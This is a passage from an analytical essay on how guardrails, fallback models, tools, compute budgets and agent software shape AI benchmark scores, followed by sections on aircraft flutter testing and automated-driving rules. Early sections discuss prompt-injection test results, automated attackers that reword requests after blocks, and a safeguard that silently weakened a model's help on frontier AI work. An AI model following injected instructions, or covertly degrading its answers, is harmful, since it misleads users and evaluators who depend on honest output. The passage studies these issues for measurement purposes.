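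Because of the link with task length, rerouting probably reduces Fable 5's observed lead by more than the simple formula implies. Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. If classifiers interrupt long tasks most often, they remove Fable 5 from the tasks where its lead is largest.

In biology, guardrails can instead raise a system's score, because the fallback model is sometimes better. BioMysteryBench tests whether models can solve puzzles from raw biological data, such as which virus infected a sample. On the problems human experts could not solve, Opus 5 scored 51.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 44.1%. If Fable 5.1's biology classifier sent such a problem to Opus 5, the guarded system could score higher than the unguarded model.

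### Attacks that succeed against the fallback model

The same selection affects security tests. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. paddo reports several tests of these attacks from Anthropic's system card. In one test on coding agents, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that testers had sent to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 answered the remaining 369, and none of those attacks succeeded. In a test with a stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without a successful attack, and every attack that succeeded came through a fallback model.

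Because all 369 attacks failed, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate at about 0.8%. But this bound applies only to requests that the classifier let through. The classifier had removed the other 95% of requests, presumably including the most dangerous ones, so Fable's perfect record may be partly due to facing easier attacks.

paddo draws a different conclusion, that the guardrail sends the riskiest requests to the model least able to withstand them. The test results can't establish this by themselves, because the fallback model faced the harder requests. A fair comparison needs the same attacks on both models. Anthropic did make a comparison of this kind in its tests of alignment, which measure how often a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. As paddo quotes it, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because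 the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. That supports paddo's conclusion to some extent. It suggests that the guardrail can hide some of the main model's own resistance to misuse as well as its skill.

### How BridgeBench fell from 86.2 to 25.9

After Fable 5 returned in July, its sharpest drop was on a debugging test in the benchmark BridgeBench, from 86.2 to 25.9. Saxton, citing a report by the news site Decrypt, says that only three of the twelve tasks in the run reached Fable 5. The new classifier rerouted the other nine, and the benchmark scored each of them as zero. Many users had taken the drop as proof that Anthropic had made the model less capable.

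With f = 0.75, m = 86.2 and b = 0, the formula predicts a score of about 21.6, reasonably close to 25.9. If this explanation is right, the routing and the scoring rule caused nearly all of the drop, and the model itself may not have changed.

The figures are not quite consistent, however. If the twelve tasks count equally and nine score zero, the highest possible result is 25. A score of 25.9 means that some tasks counted for more than others, that a rerouted task earned some credit, or that the second-hand account has a detail wrong. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the main explanation, but it makes these numbers unreliable for estimating how well Fable 5 did on the three tasks it received.

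The July score was misleading only as a measurement of the model itself. It was still useful to developers who planned to use Fable 5 for debugging without a fallback model, because they needed to know that the classifier would stop most of the work.

### Safeguards that users could not see

Users of the July version could at least find out that a different model had answered. The first version of Fable 5, released on June 9, also had a safeguard that weakened its help with developing frontier AI (the most advanced models) without notifying the user. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, says the policy discreetly hamstrung researchers who used Fable 5 to create competing models.

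Anthropic limited this kind of help because it might speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but an unenforced ban would most benefit the companies most willing to break it. Anthropic said the limit was narrow. It covered work such as building the software that trains a large model across many computers, or designing the chips for it, and should not have affected most AI research.

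Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, objected that evaluators would not be able to tell a failure of the model from the effect of the safeguard. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 AI development tasks. If a visible safeguard blocked 30 of the tasks, the evaluator knows that the model solved 40 of the 70 it attempted. Its unrestricted score must be between 40%, if it would have failed all 30 blocked tasks, and 70%, if it would have solved them all. If the safeguard is invisible, it might have caused any of the 60 failures, so the unrestricted score could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

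These tasks mattered particularly to evaluators because the ability to do AI research is one of the main things that people worried about rapid AI progress want to measure. The safeguard would have made Fable 5 look worse at it.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. On June 11, it changed the safeguard so that flagged requests went to an Opus model, as they did in cybersecurity and biology, and rewrote the system card to match.

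### Is it better to hide a limit?

A serious argument for invisible limits is that an attacker who sees a block learns which request went too far and can reword it. Anthropic tests its own safeguards with an automated attacker that has 400 turns to complete a task and starts again or goes back a few steps when it meets a block. This strategy works only if the attacker can recognize a block. If it instead gets a spoiled answer that looks like an honest attempt, it has much less to work with and may waste time on code that doesn't run properly.

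But an invisible limit also misleads people who have done nothing wrong. A student whose project resembles frontier AI development might abandon a good idea because the model's code for it performed badly. If the guardrail had been visible, the student could have tried another tool, applied for access or complained about the false alarm. Complaints also help the developer, which would otherwise have to find its false alarms by itself.

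Secrecy also protects less against the companies Anthropic was most worried about. A company that can train a frontier model has engineers who measure how well their training code runs and can compare Fable's suggestions with those of other models. They would probably notice that something was wrong before a student or a small evaluation team did.

Visible limits therefore look like the better choice for a model that the public uses and outsiders test, especially when a fallback model can still give some help. Hidden limits are easier to defend where a single successful request could do great harm and few honest users would make such a request. Even then, a developer could give trusted evaluators a list of the affected requests after testing ends. The evaluators could then correct their results, and attackers would not learn which requests were limited while they were still making attempts.

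Users of the first Fable 5 were in the same position as the Praetor 500 crews, who did not know that a limiter was weakening their commands. The aircraft recorded enough data for investigators to find the limiter's activations afterwards, but an evaluator who has only the text of a model's answers has no such record.

### How to report a guarded score

Some guardrails return an empty reply, with no refusal or explanation. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for testing dangerous capabilities that counts these empty replies separately. In its tests of 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, one model returned empty replies in 78.6% of the turns in conversations with a simulated attacker.

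To measure harm, the framework by Jin and colleagues classifies each reply as an explicit refusal, an empty reply or an answer. A judge model then rates how harmful the answers are on a scale from 0 to 100. Jin and colleagues calculate the average harm per request in two ways. One treats an empty reply as harmless, because the user received nothing. The other assumes that, without the filter, the model would have treated the requests that got empty replies as it treated the ones it answered.

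Suppose a model gets 200 requests. It refuses 40, returns nothing for 60 and answers 100, and those answers have an average harm rating of 50. If empty replies count as harmless, the expected harm per request is 0.5 × 50 = 25. If they count as answers of average harmfulness, it is 0.8 × 50 = 40. The 25 describes the product people use today, while the 40 is an estimate of what they might get if the filter behind the empty replies failed.

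That estimate assumes the data are missing at random, which is doubtful here because a filter is designed to catch the most dangerous requests. The expected harm would be 55 in the worst case, where all 60 missing answers would have had a harm rating of 100, and 25 in the best case, where the model would have refused all 60 requests. A report could give this range alongside the two estimates.

FUSE doesn't always separate silent drops from failures. Its multiple-choice test of knowledge counts an empty reply as a wrong answer, so a filter that blocks questions about biology would make a model look ignorant of biology. A test of Fable would also need categories for answers from a fallback model and answers that a safeguard has weakened, and FUSE has neither.

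Some testers already state which system they measured. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis labelled its result for Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8". A label like this prevents the worst misunderstandings, but a reader also needs to know how often the fallback model responded, which guardrail version was running and how the tester scored blocked tasks.

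Anthropic ran 324 trials of Fable 5.1 on Toolathlon, a test in which models use office software and other applications, and 77.8% succeeded. A fallback model partly or fully completed 11 of the trials. Classifiers ended another 4, which Anthropic counted as failures.

These counts imply that Fable 5.1 would have scored between 74.4% and 82.4% without its safeguards. It succeeded in 252 of 324 trials. The upper limit assumes that all 11 fallback trials failed and that the model would have succeeded in all 15 affected trials by itself, for a total of 267 successes. The lower limit assumes that all 11 fallback trials succeeded and that the model would have failed all 15 affected trials, for a total of 241.

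Anthropic compared Fable 5.1's result with scores of 79.9% for Opus 4.8 and 80.6% for Opus 5, both measured with safeguards off. Fable 5.1 appears to be the weakest of the three, but both other scores fall inside its range of 74.4% to 82.4%. Although the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of the trials, they left the order of the three models uncertain.

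## Limits on tools, computing budget and test difficulty

An AI model tested without guardrails still operates under restrictions. The tester has to decide which tools the model can use, how many attempts and how much computing it gets, what software runs it, and how hard the hardest task is. Each choice can lower or cap the model's score.

### Tools

A model that can run a program will multiply two 20-digit numbers correctly almost every time, while a model that has to work through the digits in text can make a mistake at many steps. A low score without the program accurately measures how well the model multiplies in text, but it is a poor guide to what people can do with a model that can run programs.

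The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes runs in which the model could write and execute its own code. In a maze game with guards, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

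ARC Prize warns that a run in which the model can use tools measures the model and its tools together. The people who set the human benchmark had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so the model's margin over them would partly measure the advantage of having a computer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, tries to avoid this mismatch. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human experts it hires generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.

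### Attempts

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one succeeds about 65% of the time. If a reliable checker can pick out a successful attempt, the score rises from 10% to about 65% with no change to the model.

| Attempts allowed | Score with a reliable checker |
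|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

Repeated attempts help much less when the checker is poor. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt and submits the first answer that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones, then with up to ten attempts the system submits a right answer 46% of the time and a wrong one 42% of the time. Extra attempts therefore help most in fields where success is obvious, such as hacking, where an attacker knows at once whether an attack has worked. They help less in law, where it may take months to learn whether an argument succeeded.

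Attempts are also rarely independent, because some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 succeeds on half of its attempts overall, the independence formula predicts that ten attempts would solve 99.9% of the tasks, but the actual figure might be closer to two thirds.

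A model's true capability could be higher than its test results suggest, since "always failed" covers only the attempts that METR made. METR now runs each task six times, and a model with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs about 53% of the time.

### Tokens and time

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually limit how many a model can use. A model that needs 3 million tokens for a task will fail under a limit of 2 million. Long tasks reach the limit first, so a small budget makes a model look especially bad at them. METR therefore checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens.

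The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models on simulated attacks and varied their token budgets. One of the attacks, on a company network, takes 32 steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, enough to take a model from an average of 10 steps to about 16. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to performance, which had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. The scores at that budget are therefore lower bounds on what the models could do with more.

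A test's time budget can determine whether AI systems appear more or less capable than human experts. In *RE-Bench* (2024), METR gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, so the figures don't show how 2026 models would compare.

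### Agent software

The software around a model, often called a harness, controls what the model can remember from one step to the next. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, did so badly on ARC Prize's games.

OpenAI found two causes in the official software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again with only a record of past moves and some brief notes. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

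These percentages measure how efficiently a player gets through the games compared with a human baseline, not the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol's margin over that tester was therefore about −35 points with the official software and −10 with OpenAI's settings. The difference in settings accounted for about 25 points of the 35-point shortfall.

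ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways. Its standard set-up carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize varied how much the model reasoned before acting and recorded the score and the cost of each run on games that it does not publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
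|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the adapter, the model scored 96.7% without any extended reasoning. An evaluator who saw only the column for the standard set-up might reasonably have guessed that the same model's ceiling was around 65% or 70%, because the last three increases in effort added 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points. Those gains shrank because the model kept losing its work, and more reasoning could only partly make up for that. When a score levels off as one resource grows, the cause may just be a different limit.

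The adapter's scores are flat for a different reason. They are already close to the maximum. With the adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The score is capped at 100% and can't show the size of that margin, so ARC Prize reported the number of actions separately.

In the standard set-up, the run with the most reasoning cost the least, presumably because better plans needed fewer moves. A tester who turned the reasoning down to save money would have paid more and got a lower score.

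### What a 30-point gap shows

OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard set-up in November 2026 and 100% in the one adapted to OpenAI's models. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that no model had reached 100% before.

The gap shows that the model could do better on these games than 70.3%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to the extra software, but the headline overstates the software's role. The adapter preserves and condenses the model's own work and contains no solutions to the games. The model needs it to reach 99.9%, much as a mathematician might need paper. A customer whose software discards the model's reasoning should still expect results closer to 70.3%.

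The gap also doesn't show how far ahead of its rivals OpenAI is. The developers of Strands Agents, a kit for building AI agents, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their software, compared with its official score of 30.16%. On these figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by 32.5 points if both models use the standard set-up, but has no lead if both use software that suits them. Comparing OpenAI's adapted score with Anthropic's official one would give a lead of almost 70 points. The Strands result needs some caution because outside developers can practise on the 25 public games, and a score on those would be weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own runs.

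A perfect score on these games is also limited evidence of how well a system would do other work. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world, and that it does not claim GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence.

### A common set-up or the best one

OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings its own products use, because those best match real use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since argued that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, where the model must decide for itself what to write down.

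OpenAI has the better argument if the aim is to measure what a model can do. Testing every model with the same set-up may also favor some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so software that discards that reasoning may hurt their performance more than that of a model trained differently.

The case for a common set-up is stronger when comparing models. If every company tunes its own software, the scores partly measure how hard each company tried. Companies are also more likely to look for mistakes that lower their scores than for mistakes that raise them. OpenAI, for example, began its investigation because a result seemed too low.

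The standard set-up can still distinguish between strong models. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard score rose by 7.6 points, while the best adapted score rose by only 0.1. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores, which seems right because each measures something the other can't.

METR chooses different agent software for different models but limits the tuning. It first uses a small set of practice tasks for elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. At this stage it picks the software and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set of tasks, so it can't tune the software to the tasks used for the final score.

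### An early estimate of what better set-ups add

Davidson and colleagues made the first broad estimate of these effects in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed published results on tools, prompting, agent software, ways of choosing among several answers, and further training on specially generated data.

The survey compared these different methods by converting each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a web browser raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and the model would need five times as much training compute to reach 50% without it. The browser's compute-equivalent gain is then 5. Most of the methods had a gain of more than 5, and some had more than 20, while further training typically cost less than 1% of what the original training did.

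Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and each gain holds only for the benchmark on which it was measured. Multiplying the gains together would be a mistake, because two methods may fix the same weakness. The models they covered are several generations old. But their main conclusion has held up well, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled without retraining.

### When the hardest task is too easy

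METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can do. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has the agent attempt it several times, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

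To put an upper bound on h, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. Suppose β is 0.6 and an agent solves all three 16-hour tasks it attempts, with independent results. An agent with a horizon below about 6.5 hours would solve all three less than 5% of the time, so 6.5 hours is a reasonable lower bound. But an agent with a 100-hour horizon would solve all three 42% of the time, and one with a 1,000-hour horizon would do so 79% of the time. The fit keeps improving as the horizon gets longer, so these successes set no upper bound. If the agent also attempts three 100-hour tasks and fails them all, horizons above about 250 hours become implausible.

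METR came close to this situation in February 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Understanding AI, the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made its capability difficult to bound from above. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its estimated time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. The new model was therefore probably a good deal better, but METR could not tell how much.

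When a test has too few hard tasks, failures on easy ones can raise the estimate of a system's capability. In a March analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This strictly improved the model's record, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length. Failures on very long tasks would have kept the far end of the curve low, but the set contained no task longer than 30 hours.

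Other reasonable choices moved the estimate as well:

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Correct for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Do both | 5.3 hours |

The drop in the second row came almost entirely from the five RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. METR thinks those scores are legitimate. The correction in the third row is very uncertain because it extrapolates from the effect of adding more error to the data. All the figures are within or at the edge of the original interval, which at least suggests that the interval was wide enough to reflect the uncertainty. The 80% time horizon, a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, is also uncertain, since METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double it.

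Even a precisely measured time horizon would be an uneven scale of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A margin measured as a tenfold increase in the horizon can therefore be a large or small gain, depending on where it starts. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

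METR has openly acknowledged that its tasks limit what it can measure. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on its results page that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

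Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they are expensive to calibrate. To time a task that takes a month of full-time work, METR would have to pay a skilled programmer for a month to get one measurement, and the programmer might not finish. A researcher could estimate the length instead, but METR found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labelled 160 hours could easily take 40.

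## Widening the limits step by step

When an AI model fails a task that is too long for it, METR loses only the cost of the run. An aircraft that flies past one of its limits may break up, so flight testers can't find the limit by exceeding it. Instead they use envelope expansion, which moves the permitted limit outward in steps. Engineers predict how the aircraft will behave at a slightly higher speed, the pilot flies at that speed, and the engineers compare the measurements with the prediction. They approve the next step if the two agree, and otherwise stop until they understand the difference.

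### How flutter starts

Engineers can measure the load that breaks a wing by bending it on the ground. Flutter is harder to test because it depends on the air flowing past. A wing can vibrate by bending up and down or by twisting, and each of these vibration modes has its own frequency. At low speed, the air damps both, so the shaking from a gust soon dies away. As speed rises, the two frequencies usually move closer together, until the twisting makes the air push the wing in the direction it is already bending. Each swing then gains energy, and the vibration can grow until the wing breaks. Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, notes that flutter has occurred on home-built aircraft at only 55 mph.

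The damping ratio measures how fast a vibration dies away. At a ratio of 0.04, each swing is about 22% smaller than the one before. At zero, the swings stay the same size and flutter begins.

The German engineer von Schlippe ran the first formal flutter test in 1935. He shook an aircraft at progressively higher flight speeds and plotted how strongly it vibrated, since the vibration should increase steeply near flutter. German testers used the method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during a test. According to Kehoe, the probable causes were weak shaking and poor measurement.

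An aircraft past its flutter limit may not flutter if it is shaken too weakly. In a 1950s test, pilots kicked the rudder at a certain speed and no flutter followed. Small rockets attached to the aircraft then set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. A calm flight is therefore weak evidence that an aircraft is stable at that speed unless something has disturbed the structure enough.

### Flying the X-56A past flutter

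NASA's X-56A is a remotely piloted flying wing with a span of 28 feet. Its designers gave it wings so flexible that they would flutter within its normal speed range, and a control system that moves the flaps to suppress the vibration. *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes how 31 flights raised its speed from 60 to 120 knots.

The team raised the speed in steps of 10 knots until the aircraft came within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed, and then in steps of 5. At each new speed, the controls flicked the outer flaps for a quarter of a second. Engineers on the ground estimated the damping from the response, and the team continued only if the damping ratio was above 0.04 with the control system on. The pilot then tried flight-path angles up to 10° and banks up to 45°. The engineers also measured how close the control system itself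 was to instability, and retuned it if they expected too little margin at the next speed.

Without help from the controls, the wings began to flutter at 111 to 114 knots, depending on how much fuel was on board. To confirm this, the team froze every control surface for up to four wing oscillations, watched the vibration, and switched the control system back on. About 2 knots past the flutter speed, the vibration was close to the test limits by the third oscillation, so the team stopped raising the speed for these tests.

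Raising the speed in steps of 10 knots cannot make the first flight gradual, because the X-56A needs about 65 knots to take off. Lockheed Martin had already lost the other X-56A on its first takeoff with the flexible wings.

### The flutter margin

The most common way to predict flutter is to plot damping against speed and extend the curve to zero damping. But damping can stay level or rise until just before flutter, then drop sharply. Damping is also hard to measure. Matsuzaki (2011), in *An Overview of Flutter Prediction in Tests Based on Stability Criteria*, cites a survey of flutter tests in which damping values scattered by about 30%, compared with 3% for frequencies.

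In 1964, Norman Zimmerman and Jason Weissenburger proposed a quantity that should change more gradually. It combines the frequencies of two modes, ω₁ and ω₂, with the rates at which they die away, β₁ and β₂. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, gives the formula as:

F = [(ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + (β₂² − β₁²)/2]²

  + 4β₁β₂ [(ω₂² + ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₂ + β₁)/2)²]

  − [((β₂ − β₁)/(β₂ + β₁)) × (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₂ + β₁)/2)²]²

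The formula comes from Routh's criterion, a nineteenth-century test of whether every vibration that an equation allows will die away. F is positive while the wing is stable. If either decay rate drops to zero, the middle line becomes zero and the last line cancels the first, so F is zero.

For example, a wing might have frequencies of 30 and 60 radians per second, with both modes decaying at a rate of 3 per second. F is then about 1.9 million, nearly all of it from the gap between the frequencies. At a higher speed, the frequencies might be 40 and 50 and the decay rates 1 and 9. F is then about 148,000, or 8% of its earlier value. The second mode's damping has tripled, so an engineer who watched only that mode would not have seen the margin shrink.

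Damping is much harder to measure than frequency. When Bennett (1982) dropped the damping terms in *Application of Zimmerman Flutter-Margin Criterion to a Wind-Tunnel Model*, the calculation overestimated the dynamic pressure at flutter by 30% in one case.

Dynamic pressure, q, is half the air's density times the square of the speed. If the aerodynamic forces are simple enough, F is a quadratic function of q, so three measurements at safe speeds are enough to predict where it will reach zero. Say that F is 90, 76 and 58 when q is 10, 20 and 30. The quadratic through these points is

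F = 100 − 0.8q − 0.02q²

which reaches zero near q = 53.5. Straight lines through the same data give very different answers:

| Measurements used | Predicted q at flutter |
|---|---|
| First two, straight line | 74 |
| Last two, straight line | 62 |
| All three, quadratic | 53.5 |

The line through the first two points overstates the limit by 39% in dynamic pressure, or about 18% in speed, because F falls faster as flutter approaches and data from far inside the limit barely show the curve.

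The quadratic is sensitive to small measurement errors, which change its shape. If the engineers measured the third value as 60 instead of 58, the prediction would rise from 53.5 to 60. An error of 2 in a fourth measurement, at q = 40, would move a prediction based on the last three points by only about 3. Because F was nearly linear for much of the range in his data, Bennett recommends using straight lines wherever possible and making only short extrapolations with a quadratic. In one of his cases, scatter in the measurements made prediction from low-pressure data impossible.

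### Five predictions for a wing that broke

Few flight tests reach flutter, so engineers rarely learn whether their predictions were right. Lind had data from a test that did reach it, in which NASA mounted a wing with an 18-inch span on an F-15 fighter and flew it at 21 test points until flutter destroyed the wing at an equivalent airspeed of about 460 knots.

He compared five methods. Four use only flight data: extrapolated damping, the flutter margin F, the shape of a vibration's envelope as the vibration dies away, and a statistical model of the wing's response to turbulence. The fifth, the flutterometer, starts from a theoretical model of the wing. It uses flight data to estimate how wrong the model could be, and predicts the lowest flutter speed consistent with that error.

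Lind first predicted flutter speed separately for each Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound), using test points at three altitudes. The errors at three of the Mach numbers were as follows.

| Method | Mach 0.55 | Mach 0.70 | Mach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated damping | +0.6% | −1.4% | +1.3% |
| Flutter margin F | No valid answer | No valid answer | −0.1% |
| Vibration envelope | +10.9% | No valid answer | +1.5% |
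| Turbulence model | −10.5% | −5.1% | +1.7% |
| Flutterometer | −1.2% | −1.1% | −2.2% |

Near flutter, every method was within about 2%, and F was almost exact. Farther away, F produced no usable speed because the shaking had barely excited the bending mode and too few good measurements remained to fit the curve.

The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, so Lind had to take the "true" flutter speeds for the other Mach numbers from theory. The flutterometer also relies on theory, so the comparison that makes it look best at low Mach numbers is partly circular.

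He also used all the data together to predict the flutter speed at 10,000 feet. Predictions from the four data-based methods were scattered until the test points passed 350 knots, then converged on 460 knots. The damping showed no trend toward flutter below about 350 knots, which is 76% of the flutter speed. The flutterometer produced a cautious prediction almost immediately, but its predictions never got closer to the true flutter speed. Lind therefore suggests relying on the flutterometer at low speeds and on the data-based methods near the predicted limit.

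Three of the five predictions at Mach 0.80 were still too high, by 11 to 15 feet per second, or about 7 to 9 knots. A crew that fully trusted one of them could have flown into flutter while expecting to be a few knots below it, so testers add a safety allowance. According to *Safe Flutter Determination for Wings Undergoing Large Deflections* (de Boer, Karpel and Sodja, 2023), testers stop when damping falls to 3% or they reach the edge of the planned envelope.

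Aircraft certification also includes a margin, as the FAA requires airliners to be free of flutter at airspeeds 15% beyond the design envelope, where dynamic pressure is 32% higher. Flight tests go only up to the maximum demonstrated diving speed, so the evidence for the last 15% comes from analysis and models. The rules, as CustomsMobile reprints them, also prohibit a large and rapid drop in damping near the maximum demonstrated diving speed.

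De Boer and colleagues found a way to measure the limit without reaching it. They attached a mass to a flexible wing in a wind tunnel, which raised its flutter speed, and then shook the mass. From the forces and movements, they could calculate the speed at which the wing would have fluttered without the mass. At one angle of attack, the two versions of their method gave flutter speeds 5% and 8% below the speed at which flutter stopped in direct tests. These estimates were somewhat conservative, but the wing stayed stable during the measurements.

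### What the method depends on

Envelope expansion works for flutter when four conditions hold:

- Each step is small compared with the margin that remains. The X-56A moved in steps of 5 knots near flutter, when the prediction was accurate to about 1 knot.
- Something measurable at a safe point gives warning of the limit, as F and damping do.
- The warning sign changes smoothly between test points. Kehoe considers the acceleration from one point to the next the most critical part of a test, and doubts that current methods would catch a sudden loss of damping there.
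- The crew has a way back, such as slowing down or switching the control system on again.

A new type of hazard can break all of these conditions because the engineers are watching the wrong warning sign. Li, Zhou and Yang (2015), in *A flutter boundary prediction method for the three-dof wing*, simulated a wing with a movable flap, which added a third mode. When flutter began at 172 metres per second, the two-mode F was still positive, so a tester who relied on it would have seen some margin left.

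A formula for three modes does reach zero at the right speed, but engineers have to know they need it. With error-free simulated data up to 85 metres per second, it predicted flutter at 168 metres per second. Errors of up to 5% in frequency and 40% in damping raised that prediction to 216. Even with only two modes in the formula, engineers have to choose the right two. In *Flutter Margins for Multimode Unstable Couplings*, only one of ten possible pairs gave consistently accurate predictions.

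### From 60 to 130 km/h on the motorway

Regulators also widen limits in steps, but often with much less evidence for each step. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without the driver's attention. The first version, in force from January 2021, capped them at 60 km/h, which in practice limited their use to traffic jams. In June 2022, the UN's vehicle regulators voted to raise the cap to 130 km/h and allow automatic lane changes, starting in January 2023.

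Raising the limit from 60 to 130 km/h was a large step. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 28 m to stop from 60 km/h and 111 m from 130 km/h. At the higher speed, it also has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy.

Experience at 60 km/h can't have supported the change much, because Honda had leased only about 100 cars with such a system in Japan, and Mercedes-Benz had begun selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany only a month before the vote. The case rested mainly on engineering requirements, such as longer sensing range at higher speeds, and on tests that each system would have to pass. These are reasonable grounds, since braking distance follows a well-understood formula, but they are weaker for hazards that are rare in traffic jams, such as a stationary car beyond a bend.

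Even after the cap rose to 130 km/h, each manufacturer still needed approval for its own system. Mercedes got approval for 95 km/h in December 2024, and only for driving in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. The vehicle ahead provides some protection because it will usually meet an obstacle first. Mercedes's increase was therefore much smaller than the regulation's and came two and a half years later.

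UN regulators have since drawn up broader rules for automated driving. These rely less on a universal speed cap and more on each manufacturer's safety case for its own operational design domain (ODD), followed by monitoring once the cars are in use. The quality of the manufacturer's evidence and the regulator's checks therefore matters more.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, also got its permits in steps, from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

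| Date | Change | Main evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Paid driverless rides in part of the city from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, but not in heavy rain or fog | Driverless tests, free public rides and a passenger safety plan |
| August 10, 2023 | Paid rides across the city at all hours, at up to 35 mph | More than a million driverless miles |
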